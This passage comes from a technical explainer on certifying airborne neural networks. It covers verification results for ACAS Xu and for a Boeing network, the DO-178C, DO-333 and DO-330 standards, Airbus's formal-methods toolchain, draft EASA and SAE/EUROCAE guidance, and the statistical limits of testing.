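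Property 2 is more troubling. It covers much slower intruders more than ten miles away, and 35 of 36 networks sometimes scored "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this was "later determined to be acceptable behavior", because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. That explains why the previous turn scored best, but not why flying straight on scored worse than a turn the other way. Accepting the explanation also removes the whole rule, which applied only to networks whose previous advisory was a turn. The researchers may have been right to accept the behaviour, but they changed the specification after seeing the result.

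Boeing's second network raises the same question. It predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground, and it rejects the landing if the probability is above 75%. Its eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of the vehicle. Kouvaros and colleagues tested the network near 50 situations that had ended in a collision in Boeing's simulator. At the largest permitted change, Venus found counterexamples for five of them, where the network no longer rejected the landing in a nearby situation. It found no counterexamples near 50 safe situations.

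The researchers suspect that the network behaves correctly in some of these counterexamples. When they changed one input at a time, the vehicle's speed produced three counterexamples and each of the other inputs produced one. A slower vehicle may not reach the aircraft's path in time, in which case the landing should go ahead.

An engineer could test this suspicion by running the simulator again from each counterexample. The simulator labelled the training data the same way, by running each situation and recording whether a collision followed. The simulated vehicles behave partly at random, so the engineer would need repeated runs to estimate how likely a collision is. For the object detector, the only comparable reference is a person looking at the picture.

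## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

Authorities never approve aircraft or equipment on the basis of one analyser's clean result alone. The developer has to submit evidence of how it built and checked the software. For ordinary software, this evidence follows DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software by the worst effect an error could have, from level A (a catastrophic accident) to level E (no effect on safety). Fly-by-wire software like the Airbus programs in earlier sections is level A.

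### From requirement to code

Under DO-178C, developers start with high-level requirements. They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then write the source code and compile it. At each step they check the new result against the previous one and record which part came from which. These *traces* run in both directions, so a reviewer can pick any line of code and find the requirement it serves.

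Developers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must reach every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Test coverage mainly serves to find code that nobody can account for. If no test reaches a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

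### How a proof earns credit

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, allows a proof to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and the developer must state and justify every assumption behind the analysis. For Astrée, these assumptions include the input ranges and the maximum operating time. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof that assumes the processor behaves a certain way can't show that the assumption is wrong.

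A developer who replaces tests with proofs loses the coverage measurement the tests provided. DO-333 therefore sets other conditions, one of which is that the requirements must be complete, meaning that they specify the output for every input condition. That is reasonable to demand of a twenty-line function, but the ten rules for ACAS Xu in the previous section fall far short of it.

The proof also depends on the tool, which may have bugs. DO-330, the standard for qualifying tools, grades them by the harm a bug could do. A code generator whose output nobody checks could put an error into the aircraft, so at level A its makers have to develop it about as rigorously as flight software. An analyser can at worst miss an error, so qualifying it takes much less evidence, mainly a description of what the tool must do for this user and tests showing that it does so. The requirements increase if the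 developer also uses the analyser's result to drop another check.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities. A tool may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. The same reasoning supports using network verifiers that output proofs, since a developer could qualify only the small program that checks each proof and not the complicated search program.

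### What Airbus replaced

Urban and Miné summarise a process that Airbus engineers described in 2018. It combines several tools, and each covers a different part of the evidence:

| Tool | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frama-C | Each analysed function meets its contract | Whether the contract is right |
| Astrée | The program has no run-time errors | Whether its outputs are right |
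| Fluctuat | How accurate a floating-point result is | Whether that accuracy is sufficient |
| aiT and StackAnalyzer | Upper limits on running time and stack memory | What the program computes |
| CompCert | The binary behaves as the source does | Whether the source is right |

Engineers use Frama-C for *unit proofs*. They write a contract for a single C function, such as "if the input lies in [-100, 100], the result lies in [0, 1]". The tool turns the contract and the code into logical statements called proof obligations and passes them to an automatic solver. The proof covers all inputs, not just the handful a unit test would check.

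The solver settled 95% of the obligations automatically, and engineers had to guide the prover through the rest. That can still be a lot of work, since 10,000 obligations would leave engineers with 500.

Unit proofs partly replaced unit tests, and only for some parts of the software. The tools also replaced much of the code and design reviews. Airbus still needs other evidence for everything in the table's last column, including requirements reviews and tests of the assembled system.

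### Why a network doesn't fit

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on rules for machine learning in aviation since 2019. One of its presentations, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the gap in the existing standards. Developers can trace ordinary source code to functional requirements, but nobody can do this for the low-level design of a neural network, which a machine generates.

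A requirement can still apply to the network as a whole, such as "do not output 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is straight ahead". But no engineer can identify the weights that implement it, because every weight contributes to many outputs. If developers declared the weights to be the low-level requirements, checking the code against them would be easy, but it would be hard to show that the weights satisfy the high-level requirements.

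Structural coverage becomes almost meaningless. Written in C, a ReLU network is little more than a few loops around one "if", so a single input usually runs every statement. The command limiter from an earlier section should output 0 for negative inputs, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. Suppose training instead produced

y = 2 · ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(x − 1).

Both neurons are off at x = −1 and on at x = 2, so testing the network at these two points satisfies even the level A criterion. The outputs, 0 and 1, are both correct, but at x = 1 the network outputs 2, twice the limit. Tests of ordinary code can miss errors too, but there coverage at least reveals code that the tests never reached. A network has no such code. Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons would be more informative, but even a small network has far too many combinations to test.

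Because a network's weights come from data, the data must be part of the development record. In its March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02), EASA calls for all data sets to be version-controlled and traceable to their sources. For safety-related uses, the test set may not share any data point with the sets used in training. If a network fails its test and engineers retrain it, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. The image-classifier researchers who used the test images to choose their settings would not have met this condition.

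Developers also have to show that they can reproduce the training process, and they have to analyse how much the result depends on factors such as the random starting weights or errors in the labels. EASA wants them to state what they rely on the training software for and to qualify that software accordingly.

### The rules in late 2026

The texts written specifically for airborne networks are still guidance, plans or drafts:

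| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, with a person in charge |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025 | General requirements for trustworthy AI |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due by 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, up to level C |
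| FAA roadmap | Plan, 2024 | Principles for assuring AI safety |

NPA 2025-07 begins actual rulemaking. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each aviation domain's regulations. EASA's September 2026 overview does not list the second proposal among recent publications.

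The proposed Issue 03 matters most for neural controllers because many of them learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which Issue 02 left for later. The draft also explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

ARP6983/ED-324, the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, is running late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee still hoped to publish in June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, listed the end of the year as the target. The first issue will exclude reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans an analysis of that gap for June 2027.

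The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights are frozen, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses. It intends to take the details from industry standards, so the delay to ARP6983 affects the FAA too. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work that ended in 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

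EASA's Issue 02 and the SAE/EUROCAE draft both exclude networks that keep learning in service and networks at level A or B. EASA explains that there is little experience with its guidance and that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. For unsupervised learning, it initially accepts only level D.

A network that replaced the fly-by-wire software Astrée analysed would therefore have no route to approval under either document. A controller trained by reinforcement learning would also have no route, at any level, until the newer texts are final. A network trained on a table of correct answers, as the ACAS Xu networks were, is of a type the documents cover, though it may still not qualify for approval.

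### Covering the operating domain

EASA's Issue 02 requires developers to define an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the network has to work. For a camera system, these might include altitude, time of day and weather. Developers must then show that their data and tests cover these conditions.

EASA suggests, among other methods, cutting the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. A network verifier that splits its inputs uses the same kind of grid, but its proofs cover whole boxes instead of single points.

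EASA also asks developers to evaluate performance for all pairs of parameters. Suppose there are five parameters, each divided into ten ranges. There are ten pairs of parameters with 100 combinations each, so 1,000 tests are always enough to cover every pair, and far fewer may be enough. All five parameters together have 100,000 combinations, so most would not be tested. An error that occurs only at one particular combination of three parameters could easily go unnoticed.

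Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, read EASA's guidance more strictly, as requiring developers to prove that the domain contains no critical gaps. They find that existing methods neither scale well enough nor have the formal grounding to do this when there are many parameters.

### Generalisation and the limits of testing

A network may perform well on its training data and badly in flight. EASA therefore wants a number, a *generalisation bound*, that limits the difference between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation. Its example comes from statistical learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is less than

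√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples and d, the *VC dimension*, measures how many different functions the chosen kind of network can represent.

For a network with 13,000 parameters, like those of ACAS Xu, d is probably at least 13,000. If d is 13,000, a million training examples give a bound of about 26 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1.6 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It cites its 2020 joint report with Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based landing guidance.

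A separate test set works much better because the bound no longer depends on d. With a million independent test examples, a standard calculation bounds the difference below about 0.12 points with 95% confidence. This still assumes that the tests resemble real operation.

That may be good enough at level C, but not at level A. For large aircraft, authorities expect a system failure with major effects to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. DO-178C does not convert software errors into probabilities, but these limits indicate how much testing would be needed if there were no other evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in N hours takes about 3N hours of testing without a failure. A thousand simulators could complete the 300,000 hours needed to meet the limit for major failures in under two weeks,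 but would take over 300 years to complete the three billion needed for catastrophic ones.

Proofs would therefore be most valuable at levels A and B, where the current texts do not allow neural networks. At level C, developers can often rely on tests alone.

### Robustness and formal methods

Local robustness, as researchers use the term, is closer to what EASA calls *stability*, which means that ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise should not degrade the output. Developers have to verify this across the whole operational design domain, so checking twenty selected images would not be enough. EASA reserves *robustness* for adverse conditions, including fog or snow, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs deliberately constructed to cause errors.

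For both properties, EASA expects evidence mainly from test cases. It calls formal methods promising for robustness but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". Teuber and colleagues' proofs for collision avoidance show that this is too pessimistic for small networks. In EASA's own example, developers use an optimisation tool to search for harmful inputs and add them to the training data, which improves the network but doesn't prove anything about it.

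EASA is more demanding about the step from the trained network to the program on the aircraft. Developers must show that converting and compressing the network preserves its properties, and EASA expects this to require formal methods. Floating-point rounding, for example, can alter those properties. EASA considers its existing hardware guidance adequate for programmable chips but not for graphics processors, so a small network that runs without a graphics processor is easier to certify.

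*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that regulators have given no guidelines on which tools and methods satisfy EASA's objectives. A developer with a proof from α,β-CROWN would have to negotiate which of those objectives, if any, the proof satisfies.

### Approvals so far

There appears to be no public example yet of an approved airborne neural network and the evidence behind it. EASA's September 2026 overview mentions none and describes AI for assisting aircrew as still "being explored". The ACAS Xu networks were research prototypes.

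When EASA published its 2023 roadmap, it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the normal rules do not cover. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first applications within a year, initially in runway overrun alerting and then in traffic detection, neither of which steers the aircraft.

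The other uses under discussion are similar. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists uses such as visual landing, runway incursion detection and visual inspection, all of which rely on cameras. Detect-and-avoid for drones most resembles the controllers in earlier sections.

### How much of the case can a proof carry?

Runway overrun alerting is a good test of the view that formal bounds can provide much of the evidence for certification. Urban's braking-distance network is meant for this kind of alert. It has only a few inputs and can be compared with a trusted calculation. EASA already makes an exception for surrogates of this kind and lets all their test data come from a high-fidelity model. If a formal bound limited how far the network could deviate from that model, most of the remaining questions would be about the model itself, which engineers know how to validate.

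The opposing view is that most of the safety assurance must come from monitoring and system architecture. EASA allows for this with a category of evidence called safety risk mitigation, for cases where nobody can open the "black box" far enough. Industry also wants networks mainly for tasks where formal bounds help least. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), written at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, gives the example of perception in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily solve. For camera images, a proof can cover only the substitutes discussed in the previous section, such as robustness. The opposing view therefore seems right for most of the planned uses.

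When a simple level A monitor can override a component's commands, engineers can sometimes argue that errors in that component are less dangerous and develop it to a lower level. EASA's Issue 02, however, does not allow this reduction for items within a machine-learning component until there is more experience. Read literally, this means that a neural flight controller would keep the level of the function it serves, A or B, and remain excluded even with an excellent monitor.
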